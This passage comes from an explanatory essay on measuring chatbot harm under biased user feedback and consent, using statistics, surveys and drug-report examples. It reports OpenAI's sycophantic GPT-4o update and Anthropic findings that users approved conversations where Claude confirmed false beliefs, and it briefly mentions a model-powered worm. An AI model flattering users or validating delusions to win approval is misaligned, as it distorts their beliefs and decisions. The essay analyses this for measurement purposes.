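By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring use and feedback, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later described the release as "the wrong call".

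OpenAI should know what it added, what its tests found and why it went ahead, but it is much less certain about what caused the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model more sycophantic. It believes that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI doesn't report an experiment that removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes, so the episode doesn't prove that thumbs ratings made the model sycophantic.

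The OpenAI case is better evidence that favourable feedback can coexist with harmful behaviour. Nonresponse alone probably can't explain the A/B results, because they include patterns of use, which also cover people who never click a rating button. But OpenAI published no figures and didn't say whether the update did better on every measure.

User feedback also helped expose the problem within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even if most people liked the update, many others could notice and object. This supports the view that volunteered feedback is more useful for finding failures than for measuring how people are affected.

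OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block releases based on qualitative evidence, even when A/B results look good. It also planned early trials for users interested in giving direct feedback, so the participants would again be volunteers. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

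### Thumbs-ups for harmful conversations

Anthropic's data show more directly how people rate harmful conversations. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, in addition to their random sample. They compared the thumbs-up rate for each kind of disempowering conversation with the rate across all rated conversations.

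| Kind of conversation | Share of thumbs-ups, compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Could distort the user's beliefs | Higher |
| Could distort the user's value judgements | Higher |
| Could distort the user's actions | Higher |
| Shows signs that the user adopted false beliefs | Higher |
| Shows signs that the user made value judgements that weren't their own | Much lower |
| Shows signs that the user acted against their own values | Much lower |

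The first three rows cover conversations that the classifier rated moderate or severe. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it isn't just because people give more thumbs-ups when they talk about relationships than when they write software.

The last three rows probably differ because of how the classifier identifies these cases. Signs of distorted values or actions often include regret, whereas people who adopt false beliefs often don't realise that anything is wrong. In one group of about 50 such cases, users had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted people they suspected of conspiring against them, but most expressed continued belief rather than regret.

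Sharma and colleagues point out that each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked a different part of it. They also can't tell how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The description of continued belief comes from a summary by a language model, and the researchers found that such summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations.

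A high share of thumbs-ups may mean that most users approved of the conversation, or that those who disliked it left without rating. Approval is more plausible when the conversation distorted users' beliefs, because those users still hold the beliefs, but the ratings don't show how many unhappy users stayed silent.

Approval becomes a bigger problem if a company trains on it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, they generated 32 answers with Claude and used the preference model to pick the best. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as the average answer. The preference model didn't have the strong preference for disempowerment that raw thumbs ratings might suggest, but it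 didn't reliably discourage disempowerment either.

### Silent users and approving users

Reweighting can compensate for harmed users who don't rate, but it can't correct the measurement error when harmed users give a thumbs-up, and it may give those ratings more influence.

In the running example, 1,000 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, and users rate 5% of the harmful ones and 1% of the others. So far every rating has been truthful, as Morandi and Viswanathan also assume. Now suppose users give a thumbs-up to half of the 50 harmful conversations they rate. The company receives 25 complaints and 115 thumbs-ups, so the harm rate appears to be 18%.

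Suppose the company also knows every response propensity exactly. Each complaint then represents 20 conversations, so the 25 complaints represent 500, and the corrected harm rate is 5%, half the true 10%. The company would get the same rate if every user responded, because 500 of the 1,000 harmed users would give a thumbs-up.

| Rated harmful conversations that get a thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up | Apparent harm rate | After perfect reweighting |
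|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 90 | 35.7% | 10% |
| 50% | 25 | 115 | 17.9% | 5% |
| 72% | 14 | 126 | 10.0% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 5 | 135 | 3.6% | 1% |

In the 72% row, the uncorrected ratings happen to give exactly the right harm rate because two errors cancel. Harmed users respond too often, which raises the estimate, and approve too often, which lowers it. A company that corrected only for nonresponse would make its estimate worse.

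Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, extend the standard weighting methods to handle both errors. Let a be the share of harmful conversations that would get a thumbs-up if everyone rated, and b the share of harmless ones that would get a thumbs-down. After reweighting,

complaint rate = (1 − a) × harm rate + b × (1 − harm rate)

If half of harmed people don't complain (a = 50%) and no unharmed people do (b = 0), a complaint rate of 5% implies a harm rate of 10%. But a and b are difficult to find, and the method relies on the assumption that some cases are certain to be positive and others certain to be negative. The complaint rate would be 1 − a where harm is certain and b where it is impossible, so the highest predicted complaint rate would give a and the lowest would give b.

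That may be reasonable for careless film ratings, but it is doubtful for harm. The method uses the same a for every harmful conversation, although users are surely more likely to approve of a flattering delusion than an insult. It also requires a + b to be less than 1, so users must complain about harmful conversations at a higher rate than harmless ones. Among Claude's rated conversations, users gave thumbs-downs at a lower rate than average to those that could distort their beliefs. If users who didn't rate would have responded the same way, the correction would treat the conversations people complain about least as the safest.

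A company can get better evidence by reading conversations that received a thumbs-up. In the 50% row, reviewers who read all 115 would find 25 harmful ones. Users complained about another 25, so they approved of half the harmful conversations they rated. Dividing the reweighted 5% by one half, the share of rated harmful conversations that drew a complaint, gives the true 10%. This works only if reviewers recognise the harm and silent users would have approved as often as those who rated.

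### How to tell silence from approval

The Yahoo study suggests how to check that last condition. A company could request ratings after randomly chosen conversations, have reviewers identify the harmful ones without seeing the ratings, and compare the requested ratings with volunteered ones. It could then ask the same users again some weeks later. Each explanation predicts a different pattern for the harmful conversations:

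| What is happening | Volunteered ratings | Ratings requested at the time | Ratings requested weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhappy users stay silent | Mostly thumbs-up | Mostly thumbs-down | Mostly thumbs-down |
| Users approve, then regret it | Mostly thumbs-up | Mostly thumbs-up | Mostly thumbs-down |
| Users approve and never notice the harm | Mostly thumbs-up | Mostly thumbs-up | Mostly thumbs-up |

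Reweighting would fix the first case. OpenAI's plan to emphasise long-term satisfaction would help with the second but not the third, which resembles that of the users who kept believing what Claude had confirmed.

If 80% of volunteered ratings of harmful conversations were thumbs-ups, compared with 50% of requested ones, about 40 ratings of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. But for a harm as rare as severe reality distortion in Claude's random sample, the company would need about 53,000 answered requests to get 40 ratings of conversations involving that harm. It could reduce that number by asking more often after conversations that a classifier flags, then weighting the answers to correct for the uneven sampling.

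Some users would ignore the requests, and their transcripts would only partly show how they differed from those who answered. Even a perfect response rate wouldn't reveal harm that users never notice. To detect that harm, the company would need evidence that doesn't depend on users' opinions, such as an independent check of whether the chatbot's statements to them were true.

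## Does the bias stay constant, and does more data reduce it?

If harmed users respond at a different rate from other users, collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't reduce the resulting error. Tracking changes in the ratings rather than their level can work, but only while the relationship between harm and response stays the same.

### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, breaks the error in any average into three factors:

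error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that responded, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and ρ is the correlation between the outcome and responding. The identity follows from the earlier covariance formula if we replace each conversation's response propensity with R, which is 1 if the user rated the conversation and 0 if not. The mean of R is f, so the error is exactly Cov(R, Y) / f. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the identity. Because this is only algebra, it holds for any data set, random or not, as long as the recorded answers are true.

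In the running example, users rate 140 of 10,000 conversations, so f is 1.4% and the middle factor is 8.4. The true harm rate is 10%, so σ is 0.3. The correlation is about 0.10, and multiplying the three gives the same error as before, 25.7 percentage points.

To get the effective sample size, we ask how large a random sample would typically be this far off. The expected squared error of a random sample is about σ²/n, so

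σ² / n_eff = ρ² × ((1 − f) / f) × σ²

n_eff = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

For the 140 ratings, this is 0.0142 / 0.0104, or about 1.4. If the chatbot became a thousand times as popular and its users behaved as before, f and ρ would not change, so the effective sample size would stay the same.

| | 10,000 conversations | 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 140 | 140,000 |
| Apparent harm rate | 35.7% | 35.7% |
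| 95% interval, if the analyst treats ratings as random | 27.8–43.7% | 35.5–36.0% |
| Effective sample size | 1.4 | 1.4 |

By this measure, reviewing two randomly chosen conversations would give a more accurate estimate than 140,000 ratings, though neither would be much use. The extra ratings only narrow the interval around the wrong number, which makes us more likely to be misled. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

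Random samples avoid the paradox because their correlation comes only from chance. Its typical size is 1/√(N − 1), where N is the population size, so it's about 0.01 for 10,000 conversations and 0.0003 for 10 million. A correlation caused by users' habits doesn't shrink as the population grows.

Even a tiny correlation can make a large sample much less accurate. Using a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would have measured his support about as accurately as answers from a random sample of 400.

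The correlation ρ changes with the response rate, so collecting more ratings doesn't necessarily help. If everyone rated ten times as often, ρ would rise from 0.10 to 0.35, and the 1,400 ratings would still have an effective sample size of 1.4. More responses help when they come from people who were under-represented. If the company narrowed the gap in response rates from fivefold to twofold, the effective sample size would rise to about 13.

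The company can't calculate ρ from its ratings, because they include only users who responded. Meng could estimate it for the election only because the votes had since been counted.

### A quarter of a million answers a week

Researchers could also measure the error in American surveys about COVID-19 vaccination, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the number of adults who had received a first dose. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with that figure.

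| Survey | Typical number of responses | How it found people | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Texts and emails to randomly selected households | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A standing panel recruited by post from random addresses | 4.2 points |

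In April, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. The Household Pulse's effective sample size was more than 99% smaller than its nominal size. The Axios-Ipsos intervals were much wider, but they contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

Ipsos gives tablets and internet access to panel members who lack them, and it weights its results by education, race and income as well as age and gender. The Facebook survey didn't weight by education, and people without a four-year college degree were under-represented by nearly 20 points. Weighting explains only part of the difference. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted a March wave of Axios-Ipsos by age group and gender alone, its estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey. The Household Pulse weighted by education and race, but its estimate was still badly wrong. Bradley and colleagues conclude that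 careful recruitment matters at least as much as weighting.

A small, carefully designed survey can also be inaccurate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) examined an Indian telephone survey that used random sampling and reached about 2,700 people a week. The telephone survey overestimated vaccination by 14 points on average, and its median effective sample size was 9. The Facebook survey in India, with about 25,000 responses a week, overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average and had a median effective sample size of 2.

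Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the American Facebook survey, objected to an earlier version of Bradley and colleagues' analysis. In *Big data, big problems* (2021), they point out that the gap between a survey and the truth includes measurement error as well as selection. The Facebook survey asked people whether they had been vaccinated. Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and one possible answer was that they had been vaccinated themselves. An unvaccinated person could therefore answer yes because a relative had been vaccinated, which may have reduced the pressure to lie. Reinhart and Tibshirani offer this only as a possibility, but Meng's identity can't rule it out.

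The same problem affects thumbs ratings. In the earlier example where users approved of 72% of the harmful conversations they rated, the apparent harm rate equaled the true rate. An analyst who worked backwards from the total error would get a correlation of zero, even though harmed users were five times as likely to respond.

### A steady habit can produce a changing error

Reinhart and Tibshirani also argue that their survey was built to detect changes, which it can do if its bias stays fairly stable. But the error can change even when people's response habits don't. In their example, a population is split into two equal groups. People in one group are twice as likely to be vaccinated and four times as likely to answer the survey, and nobody's likelihood of responding ever changes.

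| Vaccinated in the keener group | True rate overall | Survey estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 18% | 3 points |
| 80% | 60% | 72% | 12 points |

The error quadruples as vaccination spreads. But the estimate is always 1.2 times the truth, so the survey correctly shows that vaccination has quadrupled. Subtracting the percentages, however, gives a rise of 54 points instead of the true 45.

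The real survey behaved similarly. In the data Yang and colleagues used, the official vaccination rate rose from about 16% to 62% between early February and mid-May 2021, while the survey's estimate rose from 21% to 77%, which is also about 1.2 times the true rise.

Yang and colleagues then tested how well the survey measured week-to-week changes. The typical error was 0.7 points, and the median effective sample size was 10,113, compared with 15 for the level. The survey was good at measuring short-term changes even though its estimates of the level were nearly useless. But the weekly errors tended to be in the same direction, and they added up to roughly 10 points over about three months. This is why Bradley and colleagues reject the claim that a biased survey can be trusted to measure changes.

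Harm itself prompts thumbs ratings, but if users' rating habits stay the same, the ratings still show the true proportional change in the odds of harm. Suppose the harm rate in the running example falls from 10% to 5% and users remain five times as likely to rate harmful conversations. The harm rate among rated conversations falls from 36% to 21%, a drop of 15 points when the real drop was 5. The odds of harm fall by 53% among both rated conversations and all conversations, so a company that is confident its users' habits will stay the same should compare odds rather than rates.

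Those habits may not stay the same. When Reinhart and Tibshirani plotted their survey results against CDC data for each state, the relationship was nearly linear for several months, as their model predicts. In April and May the lines began to flatten. Reinhart and Tibshirani suggest that hesitant people may have become more willing to get vaccinated and to respond to the survey, though the CDC had also started counting vaccinated children, whom the survey didn't cover.

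In German vaccination surveys, the bias even changed direction. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. Seven of the eight that began between February and June 2021 underestimated the rate, with a median absolute error of 2.6 points. Later surveys were less accurate, and across all 34, most of the statistically significant errors were overestimates. Differences in the surveys' methods may explain some of the change, but using the earlier errors to correct the later surveys would have made many of them less accurate.

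### Publicity and age in drug reports

Drug safety reports show how much people's tendency to report can change when the product hasn't. In 2017, New Zealand's government drug-buying agency switched 45,000 patients on the antidepressant venlafaxine to a single generic version. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports of suspected side effects that followed.

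| Period | Average reports per month |
|---|---|
| Before any coverage | 6 |
| After newspaper stories, early 2018 | 25.5 |
| During television coverage, late 2018 | 79 |

Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television stories had mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month before the coverage to 24. Total reports then fell back to about their original level. Anyone who assumed that a constant share of harms was reported would have concluded that the drug became 13 times as harmful and then returned to about its earlier level of harm.

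Some of the extra harm may have been real. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects feel more of them or blame the medicine for ordinary symptoms. Publicity can therefore change both how much harm people experience and how much of it they report, and a count of reports can't separate the two.

Official warnings can have a similar effect. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* says that French reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after a warning in 2001. But Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020), in *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, found no immediate jump in reports for any of 11 substances when European regulators placed them on a list for closer monitoring, though they did find some gradual increase.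 Few patients hear about such a listing, so it may affect reporting much less than a prime-time news story does.

The number of reports also depends on reporting rules and competing concerns. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* attributes a rise in German reports about ADHD medicines between 2017 and 2018 to a new rule requiring companies to forward non-serious cases. Reports fell between 2021 and 2022, possibly because people were reporting reactions to COVID-19 vaccines instead.

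The evidence on a product's age is weaker. Many researchers expect a "Weber effect", in which reports about a new drug peak around the end of its second year and then drop. Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect*, found little sign of this pattern in American reports on 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010. According to Fierce Pharma's *Contrary to popular belief, side-effect reports on new meds*, reports rose quarter by quarter at first and then held steady. AdverseEvents (2014), the healthcare informatics company that published the study, said the study "debunks" the effect.

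Reporting patterns differ between drugs. Of three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy in *Diverging Safety Signals*, only nusinersen showed the second-year peak. *Comparison of Hemorrhagic Risk between Prasugrel and Clopidogrel* found that American reports of bleeding on prasugrel, a blood thinner, rose from 227 in one two-year period to 305 in the next. These counts also depend on how many people took each drug, so a count could hold steady even as people became less likely to report. An analyst can't assume that reporting either declines as a drug ages or stays constant.

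### Shifting attention to AI

The AI Incident Database depends on journalists, whose interests have changed with the technology. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) grouped the database's reports by subject. Robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent subjects from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of robots then declined sharply, while stories about topics such as predictive policing became more common. Reports about chatbots, deepfakes and image generators surged in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

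Reports of robot incidents may have fallen because journalists turned to other subjects, not because robots became safer. The database also took in fewer reports in 2022, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a limitation in data collection rather than a real decline in incidents. Someone who used the number of reports to measure safety would have concluded that AI became safer that year and then rapidly became more dangerous.

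The OECD found similar changes in its own monitor. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts stories into 14 themes and finds that some account for a growing share of coverage, some for a shrinking share, and others come and go. Using shares removes the effect of a general rise in reporting about AI, but each theme's share then also depends on how much coverage the other themes get. If privacy stories rose from 30 out of 100 to 40 out of 200, their share would fall from 30% to 20%.

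*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that public interest in AI inflates the number of reported incidents, but also warns that failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. The researchers suspect that the loss of coverage has a much larger effect. That loss could affect their own index, which combines database entries, lawsuits and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. From 2023 to 2025, the index grew by about 100% a year and AI use by about 350% a year, so incidents relative to use fell by over 80% in total.

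If AI had not become any more reliable, the share of failures reaching the index would have had to fall about fivefold in two years. That is large but not absurd, since the earlier estimates for chatbots and self-harm implied that the AI Incident Database's reporting share rose 3.6 times in a single year. When the insurance researchers removed one or two data sources at a time, the index still fell in 44 of 45 combinations. This check guards against a single odd source, but it can't detect a loss of interest that affects several at once. The company disclosures provide some reassurance because they probably err in the other direction, since a company that invests more in detection finds more violations.

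### The rise in Anthropic's feedback data

The people who give thumbs ratings can change over time. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations that Claude users had rated from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, and measured how often they showed moderate or severe disempowerment potential. It became more common over that year, particularly after May 2025. The timing coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

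Sharma and colleagues don't conclude that the new models caused the rise. They warn that users may have come to trust AI more, which could lead to a real increase in disempowering conversations even if the model behaved as before. They also warn that the mix of users giving feedback may have shifted, which could make disempowering conversations seem more common even if nothing had changed among users as a whole.

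The second effect can occur without a dramatic shift in the mix of rated conversations. Suppose 8% of conversations are disempowering among people who confide in a chatbot, and 1% among people who use it for work. If the first group's share of rated conversations grows from 10% to 20%, the overall rate rises from 1.7% to 2.4%, an increase of about 40%, even though neither group's conversations have changed.

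The random sample that Sharma and colleagues studied avoids this problem, but it covers only one week in December 2025, so it can't show whether disempowering conversations were rarer a year earlier.

### Measuring both streams repeatedly

A company could find out whether the bias stays constant by drawing a new random sample every quarter and comparing it with the ratings from the same period. Dividing the odds of harm among the ratings by the odds in the random sample gives the response ratio, which the company can track over time.

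Suppose the apparent harm rate in the running example rises from 36% to 47%. The ratings fit both of these explanations, but the random sample separates them:

| | Harm rate in random sample | Harm rate in ratings | Response ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 10% | 36% | 5 |
| Second quarter, if harm increased | 15% | 47% | 5 |
| Second quarter, if harmed users became readier to rate | 10% | 47% | 7.9 |

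With 1,000 reviewed conversations per quarter, the company would detect a real rise from 10% to 15% about nine times in ten. With 400, it would miss the rise more than four times in ten. For harms rare enough to need an automated classifier, the company would have to keep the classifier and its criteria the same, or rerun the new version on old conversations. Otherwise, a change in measurement could look like a change in harm.

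Between samples, the company could use the last measured ratio to interpret its daily ratings, and draw a new sample early if the result changed sharply. It should also draw one after launching a model, redesigning the rating button or appearing in a major news story, since any of these could change who responds.

The editors of an incident database can't draw a random sample of all the harm that AI causes. The closest substitute would be to repeat the comparison with hospital records every year, using records collected the same way each time.

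## Who is missing when people must agree to share data?

A company can learn only about the conversations that its random sample could have included, however large the sample is or however often it draws a new one. Users who declined to share data are nonrespondents, and if the company excludes them, its reviewers will see none of their conversations. Other conversations fall into a coverage gap because they never reach the company or disappear before it draws the sample.

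### How companies ask

Consent takes several forms, which differ mainly in what happens when the user does nothing.

| Form of consent | If the user does nothing | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | The company gets no data | People who object, and everyone who never opens the settings |
| Opt-out | The company gets the data | People who object strongly enough to change the setting |
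| Forced choice | The product waits for an answer | People who refuse, and people who give up on the product |
| Payment or free access in exchange for data | The user gets no reward | People who don't need the reward, or who have more to lose by sharing |

Whether people must opt in or opt out can change both how many take part and who they are. *Ethical issues in implementation research* describes a trial that randomly assigned patients to an opt-in or opt-out invitation to a study of angina, chest pain caused by heart disease. Under opt-in, 38% came to the clinic, compared with 50% under opt-out. The opt-out participants were in poorer health, which suggests that the opt-in invitation missed some sicker patients.

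Much of a default's effect comes from people who never express a view. In 2019–2020, Geneva's university hospital wrote to 44,819 recent patients asking to use their records for research. In *REPRESENT*, Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues (2023) found that 23% signed, 6% refused and 64% didn't reply. The rest had died or moved. If silence had counted as consent and nobody else had objected, the hospital could have used the records of about 93% of the people its letter reached.

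### Consent bias in health records

Hospitals hold records on patients who decline research as well as those who agree, so researchers can sometimes measure how the two groups differ. *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 17 studies covering 161,604 eligible patients. Overall, 66.9% consented, with rates ranging from 37% to 93% across the studies.

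People who took part differed from those who didn't, but in no consistent direction. Two studies found women more likely to consent than men, four found them less likely, and six found no difference. All six studies that examined health found a difference between participants and non-participants. In two, participants were sicker or more disabled, and in two others they were less disabled. Even studies with high participation showed selection bias. Most studies didn't record why people were missing, so Kho and colleagues couldn't separate patients who refused from those nobody had managed to ask.

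Later studies also disagree about the direction of the bias. In Geneva, the patients who signed were older and had more illnesses, including cancer and heart failure, but were less likely to have dementia or a drug problem. At a veterans' hospital in North Carolina, the patients who consented were healthier. *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,202 men having a first prostate biopsy. The hospital had permission to study all their records, but it also asked them to join a second study that required written consent. Biopsies found cancer in 58% of the 1,238 who consented and 69% of the 964 who didn't. The rate for everyone was 63%, so a study limited to consenting patients would have understated the rate by 5 percentage points.

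The gap remained after Zheng and colleagues adjusted for age, race, year and several clinical measurements, with the odds of cancer still 59% lower among those who consented. Cancer status therefore appears to be missing not at random, given what the hospital had recorded. The size of the gap is less certain, because in separate models the odds were only 22% lower for Black patients and 47% lower for non-Black patients. The second study also asked for blood and a detailed questionnaire, which is a bigger request than a data-sharing setting in a chatbot.

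The researchers approached these men when they were due for a biopsy, so most presumably decided whether to consent before they knew the result, much as chatbot users set a sharing preference in advance. A choice made beforehand can therefore still be linked to the outcome. The medical studies give a company good reason to check for consent bias, but they don't provide a correction factor it could apply to its own data.

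### The dispute over telemetry in Go

Software developers have argued openly about how much representativeness is worth. In February 2023 Russ Cox, a Google engineer who led the development of the Go programming language, proposed adding telemetry to its tools, on by default. *Transparent Telemetry for Open-Source Projects* (Cox, 2023) describes an unusually restrained design. The tools would count events such as the use of a feature and occasionally send some of the totals to Google, without any user or machine identifier. Google would publish everything it received.

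Cox argued that bug reports miss problems users don't recognise. In 2020 the Go team accidentally made its Mac version depend on Xcode, a package of Apple programming tools, even for simple programs. Users assumed this was normal and installed Xcode. Nobody reported the fault, and the team noticed it only in late 2022 while investigating something else.

In the mailing-list discussion *Go and telemetry*, Cox (2023) argued for collecting data by default and letting users opt out. He said that most people never change a default, so an opt-in system would collect data mainly from expert users. An opt-out system would also need less data from each person. Cox calculated that about 16,000 reports a week would measure a percentage to within one point, at 99% confidence. With an estimated two million installations, each would need to report less than once a year.

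Critics objected that failing to opt out isn't the same as consenting. One professional user warned that compliance departments want a data leak to be impossible, and a setting that someone could forget to change wouldn't satisfy them. Another participant suggested that Go keep displaying a warning until the user turned telemetry on or off. A commenter in the parallel GitHub discussion, *telemetry in the Go toolchain*, thought informed consent might justify an opt-in system even if its data were only a tenth as useful. *Google's Go may add telemetry that's on by default* reported that others distrusted Google.

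Sixteen days after the proposal, Cox announced that the system would be opt-in. The programmer Filippo Valsorda replied that critics had forced through a "dramatically less useful and marginally more invasive design". It was more invasive because, with fewer participants, each one would have to report more often.

The early results supported Cox's prediction. According to The Go Blog's *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond*, about 100 people enabled uploading after the first release in October 2023, and almost none used Windows. The team then added a prompt to the Go extension for VS Code, a code editor. By September 2024, the team had shown the prompt to 5% of the extension's users and had about 1,800 participants a week. A random sample of that size would be accurate to within about three percentage points at 99% confidence. But VS Code users were now over-represented, and a larger sample recruited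 the same way would have had the same skew.

Even so, the telemetry uncovered real bugs that users would probably never have reported, which supports using volunteered data to find failures. Uploading was still opt-in in November 2026, according to Go's telemetry page. Microsoft, however, announced opt-out collection for its own version of Go, starting with Go 1.25 (Adams, 2025, *Microsoft build of Go Telemetry*).

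### Who gave their conversations to WildChat and LMSYS

Researchers outside AI companies often rely on conversations that users have agreed to make public. To build *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to the models behind ChatGPT on Hugging Face from April 2023. Users needed no account but had to agree twice to the collection and publication of their conversations. The first full release contained about a million conversations from some 205,000 internet addresses.

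*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) describes a collection of similar size, gathered from a free website between April and August 2023. Its 210,479 users could chat with one model or compare two, and they consented by accepting the terms of use. Liu and colleagues say these users were mainly evaluating models, and found that their conversations were shorter and contained more edge cases than WildChat's.

Zhao and colleagues expected WildChat to over-represent people in technology and members of the Reddit forums where people had shared the link. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that free, anonymous access may also have attracted people on lower incomes, people in countries without ChatGPT, and people who wanted to test the models with prohibited requests. About a quarter of the users' internet addresses were in Russia or China.

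Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. For each service, the next table covers only people who used it on ten days or fewer.

| Subject | Share of Copilot conversations | Share of WildChat conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
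| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

WildChat's users as a whole most closely resembled Copilot's heaviest users. WildChat also contained many near-identical prompts, apparently from automated scripts, especially after August 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson left out the later data. Copilot is an imperfect benchmark because it was attached to a search engine and the study covered only its English interface. But the two datasets differ enough that a harm rate from WildChat would be a poor guide to ordinary chatbot use. Researchers still use WildChat to describe ordinary use. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) does so, while acknowledging that the people in WildChat selected themselves.

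How people share conversations can strongly affect how much harmful material they contain. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation filter on several collections. It flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had chosen to post. The services differed in other ways, but the nearly fortyfold gap between WildChat and ShareGPT is consistent with users' incentives. An anonymous service attracts people with something to hide, while people who post a conversation usually pick one they're happy for others to see. *ShareChat* (2025), a newer collection of publicly shared links, acknowledges this selection bias.

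People can also donate their chat histories directly. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) recruited American crowdworkers who had held at least 50 conversations and were willing to upload them, but cautions that some may have left conversations out. Selection can continue after people consent. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) notes that the larger WildChat collection began with about 4.8 million conversations, but its creators filtered out toxic ones, leaving about 3.2 million in the public version. A study that used the public version to measure harm would miss many of the most relevant conversations.

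### What a chatbot company can draw from

Companies usually have far broader access to their own logs. In late 2025, the main consumer chatbots relied largely on opt-out consent for training. OpenAI could train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user switched off "Improve the model for everyone". Anthropic had asked Claude users to choose, with the switch preset to allow training. Google could use an adult's Gemini conversations to improve its models unless the user turned off "Keep Activity". Companies change these settings often, so an analyst needs to know which rules applied when each conversation took place.

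When users refused to let their conversations be used for training, all three companies still kept those conversations for at least a short time and could check them for abuse or other safety problems. A company that samples only conversations cleared for training misses everyone who opted out, but it can include many of those people if its terms let it sample everything it holds for safety purposes. A published harm rate is hard to interpret unless the company explains which conversations were eligible.

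Rating a conversation can also count as consent to share data. OpenAI's rules allowed it to train on a conversation a user had rated, even if the user had opted out of training. Someone who knew this and cared about privacy would have had a reason not to press thumbs-down after a sensitive conversation.

Business accounts create a different gap because the employer usually agrees to the terms, so an employee who wants to share a worrying conversation may have no way to do so. Sharma and colleagues drew their 1.5 million conversations only from Claude's consumer service, so their results don't cover Claude's use inside companies. Some business customers also sign zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store conversations after answering, so reviewers have nothing to read later. If the contract allowed it, the provider could run a classifier during the conversation and keep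 only anonymous totals.

Deleted chats can bias a sample even if every user has agreed to share. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, and users delete 20% of the harmful ones but only 2% of the others before the company draws its sample. The remaining logs contain 800 harmful conversations out of 9,620, so the harm rate appears to be 8.3% instead of 10%. Selecting conversations on the day they happen would reduce this bias, but keeping copies after users delete them would defeat the purpose of deletion.

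Consent settings cannot help when someone runs a model on their own computer. Matias and Zhang describe a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer might have no record of it, and investigators would have to start with the victims' machines.

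### When people who share meet less harm

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, and 60% agree to share their data. In one month, those who share experience a particular harm at half the rate of those who don't.

| | Users | Users harmed | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share their data | 6,000 | 300 | 5% |
| Don't share | 4,000 | 400 | 10% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 700 | 7% |

The company's logs show a harm rate of 5%, which is two percentage points, or 29%, too low. Reading every shared conversation wouldn't correct this error. If a new default raised sharing to 90% and the remaining users were still harmed at twice the sharers' rate, the logged rate would be only 9% too low. But the people who still refused might be those most at risk. If they were harmed at four times the sharers' rate, the logged rate would be 23% too low.

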